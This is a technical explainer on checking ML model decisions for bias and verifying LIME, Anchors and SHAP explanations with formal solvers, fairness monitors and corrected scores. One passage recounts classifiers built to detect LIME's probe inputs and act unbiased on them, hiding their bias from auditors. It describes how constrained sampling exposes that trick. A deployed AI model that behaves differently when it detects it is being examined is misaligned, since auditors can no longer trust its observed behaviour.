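The similarly named method in *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks* (Wicker, Heo et al., 2022) instead trains a network so that its gradients stay almost the same when the input changes slightly. This makes gradient-based explanations harder to manipulate, but doesn't stop the network from using a particular feature. For example, adding a fixed bonus to every man's score doesn't make a model's gradients any less stable.

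The method can still help find bias. Wicker and colleagues deliberately biased the labels in the Adult and German datasets and measured the protected feature's share of the gradient. This share revealed the bias more clearly in networks trained with their method. They recommend it as a supplement to a full fairness evaluation.

### Checking the correction

Retraining produces a new model, so the proofs about the old one don't apply to it. The developer should recompute explanations, starting with the cases that failed.

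Suppose the retrained lender now approves applicants with a job if they want a small loan (C) or are men. The woman with a job and no credit record asked for a small loan, so she is approved, and her sex no longer matters. Her abductive explanation is now {B, C}. The inclusion of loan size is a warning, because a job should be enough on its own. For a man in the same position, {B, P} is another explanation. This proves that the model is still biased, by Darwiche and Hirth's theorem. It would reject the same woman if she asked for a large loan.

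A test set with only small loans would not have revealed this. If 1,000 randomly chosen applicants pass the test, up to about 3 in 1,000 people in the same population could still receive a biased decision, at the usual 95% confidence level. The result is even weaker evidence about people unlike those in the sample. If the failed cases are added to the training data, the new model is more likely to get them right, so the developer also needs new cases to test it.

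A solver can determine whether the model is biased by repeating the bias test for the whole model. For boosted trees, this is fast enough to do after every retraining, but for a large neural network, the search may never finish. In that case, the developer can prove only that individual decisions are unbiased and has to treat all other decisions as untested.

Accuracy needs to be checked separately for each group. In the 2023 skin experiments, combining the gradient penalty with guaranteed ranges raised accuracy on harmless lesions without a patch from 55.9% to 66.6%, and the average over the groups rose slightly, from 77.3% to 78.4%. But accuracy on cancers fell from 79.6% to 68.9%, so the corrected network missed about 50% more cancers than the original. A hospital might reasonably prefer the original network or use neither.

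If the lender measures accuracy against past decisions by biased loan officers, a fair model will seem less accurate because it disagrees with those decisions. Records of who repaid are better test labels, but the lender has none for the people it rejected.

### Which checks can run on every decision?

If the solver has proved that the whole model is unbiased, the proof covers all future decisions until the model changes, so there is no need to repeat the bias test for each applicant. Checking every decision makes sense when a model is in use even though it failed the test or was too large for it.

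For a table of applicants, this check can take very little computation. With two sexes and five racial categories, the lender can run the model nine more times, once for each other combination, and compare the results. These runs cover every permitted combination, so the lender can prove whether the decision is biased without using a solver. The lender can send any biased decision to a person before the applicant hears about it.

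A verifier is necessary when the protected features have too many possible values to try them all, as with names in a text. For boosted trees, a full explanation takes seconds, which is fast enough for a loan decision but not for a card payment. The bias check alone should usually be faster. For large image networks, an engineer could examine only a sample of decisions after they are made.

Another option is to compare each decision with earlier ones. *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues, 2025) presents a program called Clemont that does this. It stores every decision and raises an alarm when two similar inputs have led to clearly different outputs. It also lists the earlier cases that conflict with the new one so that a person can examine them. Clemont doesn't require knowledge of how the model works. It took from a fraction of a second to a few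 seconds per decision, even for models with over 350 million parameters, which is far more than the networks in the work on formal explanations have.

But Clemont can only compare people who have applied. If the lender rejects a woman with a job, it raises no alarm until a similar man applies and gets a loan. A verifier can find the bias from her application alone, because it constructs the man's application itself. Gupta and colleagues prove that an alarm means the model breaks the rule about similar inputs, but a model can also break the rule without triggering an alarm during a run.

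### How statistical monitors differ

Statistical monitors estimate how differently a system treats whole groups. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that updates its estimate after each decision, in less than a millisecond. For a bank, the program might estimate with 95% confidence that the approval rate for one group is between 3 and 9 percentage points higher than for another. The range narrows as more people apply. The paper combines and extends the team's earlier papers, such as *Monitoring Algorithmic Fairness under Partial Observations* (2023).

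The monitor's 95% guarantee comes in two versions. In the weaker one, each range has a 95% chance of being correct at the moment the monitor reports it. A bank that looks at thousands of ranges will almost certainly see some wrong ones, and may raise a false alarm. In the version added in 2025, there is at least a 95% chance that all the ranges are correct, including future ones. These ranges are wider, so it takes longer to detect a real difference, but a bank that wants to act on the first alarm needs this version.

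Small differences in approval rates take a long time to detect. If the rates are 52% and 48%, a simple calculation shows that about 1,200 applicants from each group are needed before the range for the difference is likely to exclude zero, and the stricter version needs more. A verifier, however, can prove on the first day that a single decision is biased.

The statistical guarantee also assumes that the bank and its applicants form a random process whose probabilities stay fixed. If only part of the process is observable, such as an applicant's group but not the credit score, the guarantee also requires knowing roughly how quickly the process settles into a stable pattern. Henzinger and colleagues tested a prototype on standard lending and college admission examples from fairness research, which is easier than monitoring a real bank whose applicants change with the economy.

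A statistical monitor can detect the effect of proxies such as postcodes, which the bias test misses. To measure that effect, the bank has to record each applicant's group, even though the model must not use it. A difference in approval rates can also come from real differences in credit records, so after an alarm someone still has to find out which features cause the gap and whether the bank should be using them.

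## How can it check and repair LIME and Anchors explanations?

Developers can keep using LIME or Anchors and still get a guarantee. Both tools can return a short list of features, and a verifier can test whether those features are enough to determine the prediction. In their 2019 paper, Ignatiev and colleagues describe XPlainer, a program that checks these explanations for boosted trees. It repairs an explanation that fails the check and refines one that passes.

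### Validate, repair and refine

The program calls the solver once to validate an explanation. If the solver finds no counterexample, the explanation is robust. The program can also use the solver to find several counterexamples, which show the developer when the explanation fails.

For the pit viper, Anchors returned the rule "no hair, no milk, no teeth and no fins". The toad, which the model classifies as an amphibian, is a counterexample. So is any feathered animal that meets the four conditions, because the model would classify it as a bird.

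To repair an explanation, the program starts again from the full input and deletes one feature at a time, but it tries the features outside the heuristic explanation first. Deletion is most likely to succeed early on, so this order tends to preserve what the heuristic tool found. The repair of the pit viper's rule has two stages:

1. The program tries to drop the 13 features that the rule doesn't mention. It succeeds with nine, including venom, and has to keep feathers, backbone, legs and tail.
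2. It tries to drop the rule's own four conditions. Hair and teeth go, because the model never tests for them, while milk and fins stay.

The repaired explanation has six conditions, two of them from Anchors. The pit viper doesn't show the benefit of the new order well, though, because both of its abductive explanations contain milk and fins. The order would matter if the Anchors explanation had included venom, because the program would then drop the tail first and keep venom.

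The repair doesn't always make the smallest possible change. Suppose the abductive explanations are {x₁} and {x₂, x₃}, and a heuristic tool returns only {x₂}. If the program tries removing x₁ first, it ends with {x₂, x₃}, which adds one feature to the tool's explanation. If it tries removing x₃ first, it then has to keep x₁ but can drop x₂, so it ends with {x₁}, which shares no features with the tool's explanation. Ignatiev and colleagues accept this because finding the smallest change is probably about as hard as finding the shortest explanation, while their repair needs only one solver call per feature.

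Refining applies to explanations that already hold. The program runs the same deletion pass, but only over the features in the explanation. If a tool explained the bear's classification with "milk, hair and four legs", the program would need at most three calls to reduce this to "milk".

### An audit of 15,467 inputs

Ignatiev and colleagues checked the explanations LIME and Anchors gave for every distinct input in the five datasets from their timing tests. They used the same boosted tree models, with 50 trees per class. Three of the datasets (Adult, Compas and German) also appear in the bias tests. Lending contains loans from the website Lending Club, and the model predicts which will turn out bad. Recidivism contains records of people released from North Carolina prisons in 1978 and 1980, and the model predicts who will reoffend.

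The table divides each tool's explanations into three groups. Some fail to guarantee the prediction, some guarantee it but contain unnecessary features, and the rest are abductive explanations.

| Dataset | Inputs | Anchors: fails | Anchors: unnecessary features | Anchors: abductive | LIME: fails | LIME: unnecessary features | LIME: abductive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 5,579 | 80.5% | 1.6% | 17.9% | 61.3% | 7.9% | 30.8% |
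| Lending | 4,414 | 3.0% | 0.0% | 97.0% | 24.0% | 0.4% | 75.6% |
| Recidivism | 3,696 | 99.4% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 94.1% | 4.6% | 1.3% |
| Compas | 778 | 84.4% | 1.7% | 13.9% | 71.9% | 20.6% | 7.5% |
| German | 1,000 | 99.7% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 85.3% | 14.6% | 0.1% |

Across all inputs, about 64% of the explanations from Anchors and 61% of those from LIME fail. LIME seems slightly better on most datasets, but the researchers gave it information that a developer using LIME alone doesn't have. LIME's user must set the number of features to return, and the researchers set it to the length of an abductive explanation that XPlainer had already computed. Even with this information, LIME returned an insufficient set for 85% of the applicants in the German data, where the abductive explanations average nine features.

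Anchors sets the number of features in each rule, and most of its rules have too few. The next table shows the average number of features per rule before and after XPlainer repaired or refined the rules, and the average time each step took.

| Dataset | Features in data | Anchors, features | After XPlainer, features | Shortest possible, features | Anchors (s) | Validate (s) | Repair (s) | Refine (s) |
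|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 12 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 3.9 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| Lending | 9 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| Recidivism | 15 | 3.3 | 6.0 | 5.5 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Compas | 11 | 2.2 | 4.4 | 3.6 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| German | 21 | 2.2 | 9.0 | 6.3 | 0.39 | 1.33 | 8.26 | 1.89 |

The lending result is probably good because one feature is often enough to settle that model's prediction, and a tool that samples is likely to find it. The model's shortest explanations average 1.4 features. On the German data, where guaranteeing a prediction takes at least six features on average, Anchors usually stops at about two. The longest Anchors rule for this dataset contains all 21 features, so it can't fail, but it doesn't show the applicant which features mattered.

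Validating an explanation takes less time than computing it with Anchors, except on the German data. A developer with a boosted tree model of this size could therefore check every explanation before showing it to anyone.

These failure rates are high partly because a single counterexample is enough to fail an explanation, even if it describes a person who could not exist. Marques-Silva (2023), in *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*, acknowledges this criticism of the audit and says that later tests gave less negative results on average when they accounted for known links between features. He still thinks such explanations are unlikely to make AI more trustworthy. His paper reprints the 2019 percentages for Anchors, so it doesn't count as a second audit.

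### How often does a failed rule fail?

The audit gives the same result for a rule that fails for one input in a million as for one that fails for half of all inputs, so telling them apart requires counting. For small neural networks, Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues did this in *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting* (2019). They counted the allowed inputs that fit a rule and calculated the share that get the same prediction, which is the rule's precision.

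The precision of the pit viper's rule is simple enough to calculate by hand. The rule's conditions on milk and fins determine the results of two of the model's seven tests. If each of the other five has a yes-or-no result, there are 32 combinations. The model predicts reptile only if the animal has no feathers, doesn't have six legs, has a backbone, and has venom, a tail or both. Three combinations meet these requirements, so the precision is 3/32, or about 9%. Features that the model never tests don't affect this figure, because they multiply the number of reptile combinations and the total by the same amount.

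This count treats all 32 combinations as equally likely, including a feathered animal with no backbone. If the inputs resembled real animals more closely, the precision would be different.

For a neural network, listing the combinations would take too long, so the researchers translated the network, the rule and the set of allowed inputs into one logical formula. They then used a model counter, a program that counts a formula's solutions. (Logicians call a solution a "model", which has nothing to do with machine learning.)

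The networks can be translated into logical formulas because they are binarized, meaning their weights and the signals between layers are all −1 or 1. Suppose a unit outputs 1 when x₁ + x₂ − x₃ is at least 0.4. Each of the three terms is −1 or 1, so the sum can only be −3, −1, 1 or 3. The unit therefore outputs 1 only when at least two of the terms are 1, a condition that a logical formula can express exactly. For networks with about 25 units per layer, the formulas had between 21,000 and 75,000 variables.

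Narodytska and colleagues took 300 random inputs from each of three datasets. They compared the precision Anchors reported, about 0.99 on average, with the precision they calculated by counting.

| Dataset | Network's accuracy | Average difference, all inputs | Average difference, nearby inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | 0.83 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Adult | 0.82 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Recidivism | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.21 |

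Nearby inputs are those that fit the rule and differ from the original in at most half of the remaining features. This is the fairer comparison because Anchors is meant to describe a model's behavior around one input. The differences are smaller here, but still much too large for a tool whose precision threshold was 0.95, at least if a user takes that figure to apply equally to all nearby inputs.

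The counts are also estimates. Narodytska and colleagues ran the counter with settings that guarantee only an 80% chance that each count is within a factor of 1.8 of the truth. An error that large could account for all the differences in the table. They rely instead on earlier tests, in which the typical error was about 4%, and on their own preliminary experiments, which gave similar results. The differences are probably real, but these experiments don't prove it.

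In the audit, 99.4% of the Anchors rules for the recidivism data failed. The counting results suggest that these rules are misleading, but less so than that figure might imply. If their counted precision is about 0.25 below the reported 0.99, roughly three quarters of the inputs that fit a rule still get the predicted class. This comparison is only rough because the two studies used different models.

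### Nearly perfect precision without robustness

La Malfa and colleagues found an even larger contrast when they tested Anchors on networks that classify film reviews and tweets. They used a verifier to check whether each rule held when each word outside the rule could move within the box around its nearest words. The box was drawn around the 15 nearest words for fully connected networks and the 25 nearest for convolutional ones.

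| Texts and network | Average precision of Anchors | Robust explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, fully connected | 0.996 | 12.5% |
| Film reviews, convolutional | 0.995 | 0% |
| Tweets, fully connected | 0.975 | 7.5% |
| Tweets, convolutional | 0.971 | 5.4% |

With only 40 texts per dataset, 12.5% is five explanations, so the differences between the rows mean little. But the overall result is clear, since at least 87.5% of the rules failed in every row.

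Anchors rules can have high precision and still rarely be robust, because precision is an average, while robustness depends on the worst case. Suppose a review has 12 words and the rule fixes two of them. If each of the other ten has 15 possible replacements, there are about 577 billion altered reviews. If one in a million of those gets a different prediction, there are more than 500,000 counterexamples, but a sample of 1,000 reviews has a 99.9% chance of containing none. Anchors would then report a precision of 1, even though a verifier would correctly find that the rule isn't robust.

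The two tests also cover different inputs. Anchors used a language model to write its altered texts, so they consist of real words that suit the context. The verifier searches the whole box, including points that don't correspond to any word. A counterexample at such a point can't lower the precision, and no user could type it.

La Malfa and colleagues had expected the rules to do better, because the boxes are small compared with the range of texts the language model can produce. That would follow if the model often produced texts inside the boxes, but it may rarely do so. A rule could even be robust within its box and still have a precision below 1, if the language model replaces a word with one from outside the box.

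A developer could run the network on the real words closest to a counterexample to see whether the rule also fails on an actual text. The published percentages don't separate failures on actual texts from failures at points between words, so they probably overstate how often a user would run into a problem.

### Keeping the whole explanation

The 2019 repair may throw away part of the heuristic explanation. La Malfa and colleagues offer an alternative that keeps all of it and adds as little as possible. If H is the set of words in the heuristic explanation, their program looks for the robust explanation E with the lowest total cost such that

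H ⊆ E.

This is called an include constraint. If all words are weighted equally, the program adds the fewest words needed to make the explanation robust. A solution always exists, because the full text contains H and is robust. The exclude constraint in the bias test doesn't guarantee a solution.

For the pit viper, H consists of no hair, no milk, no teeth and no fins. The program would have to add four conditions: no feathers, a backbone, zero legs, and either a tail or venom. The result has eight conditions, compared with six from the 2019 repair, because it keeps the conditions on hair and teeth even though the model doesn't use either feature.

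Whether to keep the hair and teeth conditions depends on what the developer wants to know. A user who has already seen the Anchors explanation can see from the four added conditions exactly what it left out. But the longer explanation still suggests that hair and teeth matter, so an engineer looking for the cause of a mistake would be better off with only the six conditions that the guarantee needs.

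Finding the smallest addition can take as long as finding a shortest explanation. It is faster to run only the first stage of the 2019 repair, which tries to drop the features outside the heuristic explanation H. This keeps all of H and adds no unnecessary features, though a different set of additions might be smaller. For the pit viper, it gives the same eight conditions. Running the second stage as well removes hair and teeth, so a developer can get both versions from one repair.

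La Malfa and colleagues present three film reviews for which their program extended an Anchors explanation, including "This one is not nearly as dreadful as expected". A convolutional network had classified all three correctly. These examples show that the method works on a real network, but three reviews are too few to estimate how many words a typical repair adds.

### In defense of a short rule

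Anchors gives only a statistical guarantee, which is weaker than what these tests check for. A precision threshold of 0.95, for example, allows exceptions. La Malfa and colleagues say that Anchors isn't designed to provide robustness guarantees. A failed test therefore shows only that its rules can't replace a proof, not that the tool is broken.

However, the inventors of Anchors also describe their rules in stronger terms. Marques-Silva quotes their definition, in which "changes to the rest of the feature values of the instance do not matter". A user who reads that sentence but not the formula will reasonably expect a guarantee.

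A better defense of shorter rules is that they apply to more cases. If each condition held for half of all loan applicants, independently of the others, a rule with two conditions would cover 250 out of 1,000 applicants. A rule with nine conditions, the average for repaired explanations on the German data, would cover about two. The longer rule is always right, but it describes hardly anyone except the applicant it was computed for. Someone who wants a general idea of how the model treats applicants would learn more from the short rule, even if it is wrong for one applicant in ten.

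That defense depends on the user knowing how often the rule is wrong and for which kinds of inputs. Counting can provide the rate, and the verifier's counterexamples can show some of the exceptions. The defense also doesn't help much when someone is looking for bias. If a model uses an applicant's sex in only a tenth of the cases that fit a rule, the rule may leave out sex and still have a precision of 0.9, even though those are the cases the auditor needs to find.

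### Choosing which inputs count

LIME normally changes each feature independently, so many of the inputs it samples could never occur. *Constraint-Driven Explanations for Black Box ML Models* (Shrotri, Narodytska and colleagues, 2022) introduced CLIME, a version of LIME that lets the user restrict which inputs are sampled. The user writes the restrictions as logical constraints, and a sampling program draws from the inputs that satisfy them, giving each an equal or nearly equal probability. CLIME then fits a linear model to the predictions for the sampled inputs, as LIME does.

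The researchers measure the quality of the result by its fidelity, the share of allowed inputs for which the linear model and the original model predict the same class. They estimate it with a statistical guarantee, and the number of samples needed doesn't depend on how many inputs are allowed. With perfectly even sampling, about 600 samples are enough to be 95% sure that the measured fidelity is no more than five percentage points too high. The program stops early if the fidelity is clearly below the user's minimum.

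CLIME only needs to query the original model, so it works even on models that no verifier can handle. On 150 formulas from the 2019 counting study, it was also about 7.5 times as fast as the model counter.

One test used a bank's records of which clients signed up for a term deposit. The constraints included facts about the data, such as that students are unmarried and under 35, and that clients the bank has never contacted have no date of last contact. Adding these constraints changed the explanations but barely changed their average fidelity, which went from 0.90 to 0.89. Also limiting the inputs to clients with no previous contact raised the fidelity to 0.98.

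The last constraint also corrected a clear mistake. Three features describe a client's previous contacts, and they have the same values for every client who has had none, so they can't explain why the model treats these clients differently from one another. All three were often among the top five features when no constraints were used, but they never appeared with this one.

On the Adult data, explanations for men without a college degree had a fidelity of only 0.68. Limiting the inputs further, to men with no recorded capital gains or losses, raised it to 0.98. The higher score applies only to this smaller group, whose predictions a linear model can approximate well. The men with recorded gains or losses still have no reliable explanation. A developer should report the constraints together with the fidelity, since anyone can raise the score by leaving out the difficult cases.

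High fidelity doesn't make a LIME explanation robust. At a fidelity of 0.98, LIME's linear model is still wrong about one allowed input in fifty, and the features with the largest coefficients don't necessarily guarantee the prediction.

Constraints can also help expose a model that hides its bias from LIME. The classifiers that Slack and colleagues built detect artificial inputs and make unbiased predictions on them. LIME's inputs are easy to detect because LIME tends to change many features at once. Shrotri and colleagues instead sampled inputs that differ in only a few features from real cases similar to the one being explained. With a limit of two features on the recidivism data, race was the top feature in 60% of the explanations. When the inputs could differ in five or more features, a harmless feature ranked first almost every time, and with ordinary LIME a harmless feature ranked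 first in all 200 explanations.

For a model without this trick, the top features hardly changed with the distance. A sudden change is therefore a warning sign, and an auditor can check for it without seeing inside the model, though a more sophisticated attack might not cause one.

### Explanations that fit some groups better

An average fidelity can hide large differences between people. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measured the fidelity of explanations separately for groups defined by sex or race. They used four datasets, on income, bar exams, deaths in intensive care and reoffending. For each, they calculated

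gap = average fidelity − fidelity for the group with the worst explanations.

For LIME, the gap ranged from 0.1 to 21.4 percentage points. The largest gap was for a neural network that predicted which law students would pass the bar exam, with students split into five racial groups. The same network design had a gap of 6.9 points on the income dataset but less than one point on the other two datasets. Gaps were smaller for logistic regression, at two points or less, probably because LIME's linear models can imitate it more closely. The group with the worst explanations wasn't always a minority.

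Such gaps can make a biased model look fair. Suppose a lender's model approves 60% of men and 50% of women, while the explanations' linear models approve 60% of men and 58% of women. An auditor who relies on the explanations will see a difference of two points instead of ten. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that this distortion always equals the difference between the groups' average errors, which are eight points for women and zero for men in this example. An explanation method with the same average error for both groups would preserve the difference in approval rates, even if it were wrong about many individuals.

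The researchers tried to close the gaps by training LIME's linear models twice, giving extra weight the second time to the samples the first attempt got wrong. For neural networks, this reduced the gaps on three of the four datasets but didn't eliminate them. Limiting explanations to fewer features makes them easier to read, but it tended to make the gaps larger. The limit also affected SHAP, which had no gap when it used every feature.

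Abductive explanations can't have a fidelity gap, because the proof covers each person's prediction separately. But they can be longer for one group than for another. If one group's explanations need nine features and another's need four, the first group gets reasons that are equally correct but harder to understand or act on. An auditor can check for this by comparing average lengths.

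## How can it check and repair SHAP scores?

A verifier can check an explanation from Anchors because it is a true-or-false claim that certain features are enough to determine the prediction. SHAP instead gives each feature a number, which a counterexample can't refute. Researchers have therefore used abductive explanations to test whether SHAP's scores point to features that matter for the prediction, and to define new scores that always pass this test.

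### What a SHAP score measures

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley published a formula for dividing a team's winnings among its players. It needs a function v that gives the value v(S) of every possible group S of players. With n players in total, player i gets

score(i) = the sum, over all groups S without i, of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where |S| is the number of players in S. The second bracket is the value that i adds by joining S. The first is the chance that exactly the players in S come before i in a random order. The score is therefore the average value a player adds when everyone joins one at a time in random order.

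In SHAP, the players are the features. A feature "joins" when it is fixed at its value in the instance, and

v(S) = the model's average output over all inputs that agree with the instance on S.

The scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the instance and its average output over all inputs.

In *The Explanation Game*, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) criticize SHAP scores using a tree with two features, each 0 or 1. The tree outputs 1 whenever x₁ = 1. If x₁ = 0, it outputs 1 − 6a when x₂ = 0 and 1 + 2a when x₂ = 1, where a is any nonzero number. The instance is (1, 1), so the output is 1.

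The tree is easier to follow as a rule for credit limits in thousands of dollars, with a = 1 and 9 added to every output (which doesn't affect the scores). Here x₁ = 1 means the applicant is a man, and x₂ = 1 means the applicant has a job. Every man gets a limit of 10, a woman with a job gets 12, and a woman without one gets 4. The instance is a man with a job, and all four kinds of applicant are equally common.

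| Features fixed | Average credit limit | Average in the original tree | Is the output guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 1 − a | No |
| Sex (x₁) | 10 | 1 | Yes |
| Job (x₂) | 11 | 1 + a | No |
| Both | 10 | 1 | Yes |

There are two possible orders. If sex comes first, it raises the average from 9 to 10, and the job then adds nothing. If the job comes first, it raises the average from 9 to 11, and sex then lowers it to 10. The score for sex is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, and the score for the job is (2 + 0)/2 = 1. In the original tree, the same steps give 0 for x₁ and a for x₂.

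But this man would get the same limit without a job. His sex alone guarantees it, and a woman with the same job would get 12,000 dollars instead of 10,000. If sex is a protected feature, the decision is biased, yet its score is zero. Since a can be any number, someone could also build a tree that gives x₂ as large a score as they like while the score for x₁ stays at zero.

### The relevance test

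In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) turn this objection into a general test. A feature is relevant if it occurs in at least one abductive explanation of the prediction, and irrelevant otherwise. Its SHAP score should be zero exactly when it is irrelevant. The scores for the credit limit fail this test because its only abductive explanation is {sex}, yet sex scores zero and at least one other feature does not.

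They base the test on claims by earlier researchers. In 2010 Štrumbelj and Kononenko, who helped bring Shapley values into machine learning, wrote that a feature with "no influence on the prediction" gets a contribution of 0. But Shapley's own rule uses a different sense of "no influence" from the relevance test. It gives zero to a player who adds nothing to any group, which for SHAP means a feature that never changes an average. The man's job changes the average over applicants of both sexes, so SHAP can follow Shapley's rule and still fail the relevance test.

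*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) points out that earlier critics had mostly found problems with the tools that approximate Shapley values. The relevance test applies to the exact values, so a more accurate tool wouldn't fix the failures the test finds.

### How often do the scores fail?

One of Huang and Marques-Silva's examples has three features and can be read as another lending rule. If applicants have a credit history, the lender approves those who repaid their past loans. If they have none, it approves those with a guarantor. The lender therefore rejects an applicant who has a guarantor and a credit history but did not repay. The only abductive explanation for this rejection is the credit history together with the failure to repay. The guarantor is irrelevant but gets a SHAP score of 0.125.

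This failure is fairly harmless. The guarantor still ranks last, since the other two scores are −0.25 for the credit history and −0.375 for the failure to repay. The positive sign of the guarantor's score is also correct in a sense, because having a guarantor makes approval more likely across all applicants.

To find out how common such failures are, Huang and Marques-Silva checked every function that assigns 0 or 1 to each combination of four yes-or-no features. There are 65,536 of these functions, each with 16 inputs, which makes 1,048,576 cases. Marques-Silva's slides collect the counts. The table compares scores by size, ignoring their signs.

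| Failure | Functions with at least one such case | Share of functions | Share of cases, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero score | 65,320 | 99.67% | 75% |
| An irrelevant feature has a larger score than a relevant one | 40,448 | 61.72% | 10% |
| A relevant feature has a score of zero | 7,800 | 11.90% | 4% |
| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero score while a relevant one has zero | 2,592 | 3.96% | 0.5% |
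| An irrelevant feature has the largest score of all | 1,248 | 1.90% | 0.16% |

The first figure, 99.67%, is the least alarming, though it sounds the worst. It counts a function even if the failure happens for just one of its 16 inputs, and the score may be tiny. Scores of exactly zero are rare because, if a feature affects the output anywhere, holding it fixed will usually shift some average a little. A user who looks only at the highest-scoring features might never notice the failure.

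The last failure is much more serious, because the feature at the top of the list has no bearing on the prediction. In his 2023 paper, Marques-Silva uses a model that outputs 1 only if x₄ = 1 and exactly two of the other three features are 1. When all four are 1, the output is 0. The first three features alone guarantee this, so x₄ is irrelevant. But its SHAP score is 0.17, while the others score −0.12 each. The signs help a little, since only the three negative scores push the output toward 0, but a developer who sorts the features by the absolute size of their scores would still start with x₄.

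This failure affects fewer than two in a thousand cases. The second row probably matters more in practice, because a ranking that puts an irrelevant feature above a relevant one can easily mislead someone. These figures don't measure how often the scores fail for trained models, because the count gives every function equal weight, including many that no realistic training data would produce.

### Replacing the average with a guarantee

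The repair keeps Shapley's formula and changes only the function v:

v(S) = 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the prediction, and 0 otherwise.

For the man's credit limit, the last column of the first table gives the values 0, 1, 0 and 1. Sex adds 1 in both orders, so its score is 1. The job never adds anything, so its score is 0.

These corrected scores always pass the relevance test:

- Suppose a feature is irrelevant. If a set that includes it guarantees the prediction, that set contains an abductive explanation, which doesn't include the feature. The set therefore guarantees the prediction without it too, so the feature never adds anything.
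- Suppose a feature is relevant. Removing it from one of its abductive explanations destroys the guarantee, so it adds 1 to the remaining features. Fixing a feature can never destroy a guarantee, so no negative amounts can cancel this out.

The idea comes from the study of voting. In 1954 Shapley and Martin Shubik measured a voter's power by how often the voter turns a losing coalition into a winning one. Here a feature gets credit for turning an insufficient set of features into a sufficient one.

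The next table shows the scores for the lender with the guarantor rule. The second applicant has a credit history, repaid the loans and has a guarantor, so the decision has two abductive explanations, {history, repayment} and {repayment, guarantor}.

| Feature | Rejected applicant, SHAP | Rejected applicant, corrected | Approved applicant, SHAP | Approved applicant, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
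| Credit history | −0.25 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/6 |
| Repayment | −0.375 | 1/2 | 0.375 | 2/3 |
| Guarantor | 0.125 | 0 | 0.125 | 1/6 |

The corrected scores are never negative, so they don't show whether a feature generally makes approval more or less likely. A user who needs to know that would have to keep the ordinary scores as well.

Marques-Silva's slides also describe a compromise. Among the inputs that match the instance on the features in S, v(S) is the share that get the same prediction as the instance. If all inputs are equally likely, this is the precision of a rule that fixes those features. For the credit limit, the compromise scores sex 1/2 and the job 0, which passes the test. But if a model outputs only 0 or 1, the scores are either the same as before or all change sign. The guarantor's score would be −0.125, so the problem remains.

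Scores that pass the test can be much harder to compute. For one class of logical circuits, a program can compute exact SHAP scores in polynomial time, but deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-complete. Since scores that pass the test show which features are relevant, Huang and Marques-Silva argued in 2023 that such scores are unlikely to be computable in polynomial time for these circuits.

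### How nuSHAP estimates the corrected scores

Marques-Silva and colleagues built a prototype called nuSHAP, which estimates the corrected scores with a sampling method from 2009. For these scores, the method amounts to the following:

1. Put the features in a random order.
2. Fix them one at a time until the fixed features guarantee the prediction.
3. Give one point to the feature that completed the guarantee.

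After many repetitions, a feature's score is the share of orders in which it got the point. An irrelevant feature never gets the point, so its estimated score is exactly zero. A relevant feature could also score zero if it very rarely completes the guarantee.

In their tests, the researchers wanted each estimate to be within 0.0015 of the true score with 98.5% probability. This can take about 660,000 random orders, by the usual formula for estimating a proportion. A verifier would be far too slow for that many checks, so nuSHAP uses the weakest kind of guarantee, which it checks only on a sample of inputs.

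To compare nuSHAP with SHAP, the researchers recorded the inputs that SHAP sampled and gave nuSHAP the same ones. They used 50 test inputs from each of ten tables of data, plus 20 handwritten digits. They then scored the overlap between the two rankings by calculating the share of features in common among the top one, the top two, and so on up to the top five. The first share has a weight of 1/2, and each later share has half the weight of the one before. Identical rankings score 0.97, or 0.94 for the iris data, which has only four features.

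The table uses the absolute values of SHAP's scores because nuSHAP's scores have no signs. The chance column shows the average score for two random rankings. The run times are presumably in seconds.

| Data | Model | Features | Average overlap | By chance | SHAP, time | nuSHAP, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult | Logistic regression | 14 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| corral | Logistic regression | 6 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
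| iris | Decision tree | 4 | 0.84 | 0.41 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| mux6 | Decision tree | 6 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| connect_4 | Nearest neighbors | 42 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 21.7 | 4.5 |
| spambase | Nearest neighbors | 57 | 0.42 | 0.03 | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| spectf | Nearest neighbors | 44 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.7 | 2.9 |
| clean1 | Boosted trees | 166 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 6.8 | 2.7 |
| coil2000 | Boosted trees | 85 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 28.2 | 1.7 |
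| dna | Boosted trees | 180 | 0.43 | 0.01 | 23.0 | 4.5 |
| Digits | Convolutional network | 784 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 281.3 | 48.9 |

Marques-Silva and colleagues conclude that there is "essentially no correlation" between the two tools' scores. That fits the digits results but overstates the disagreement on the other datasets, where agreement is always above chance and the iris rankings are nearly identical. The disagreement is still large. Two rankings with the same top feature have an agreement score of at least 0.69, so an average of 0.31 on the adult data means the tools put different features first for more than half of the people.

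nuSHAP was faster on six of the eleven datasets, including the digits, where SHAP took the longest. But it reused inputs that SHAP had already collected, so its times probably leave out the cost of querying the model.

One has to accept the relevance test to conclude from the disagreement that SHAP is wrong. The tools estimate different quantities, so their rankings could differ even if both were perfectly accurate.

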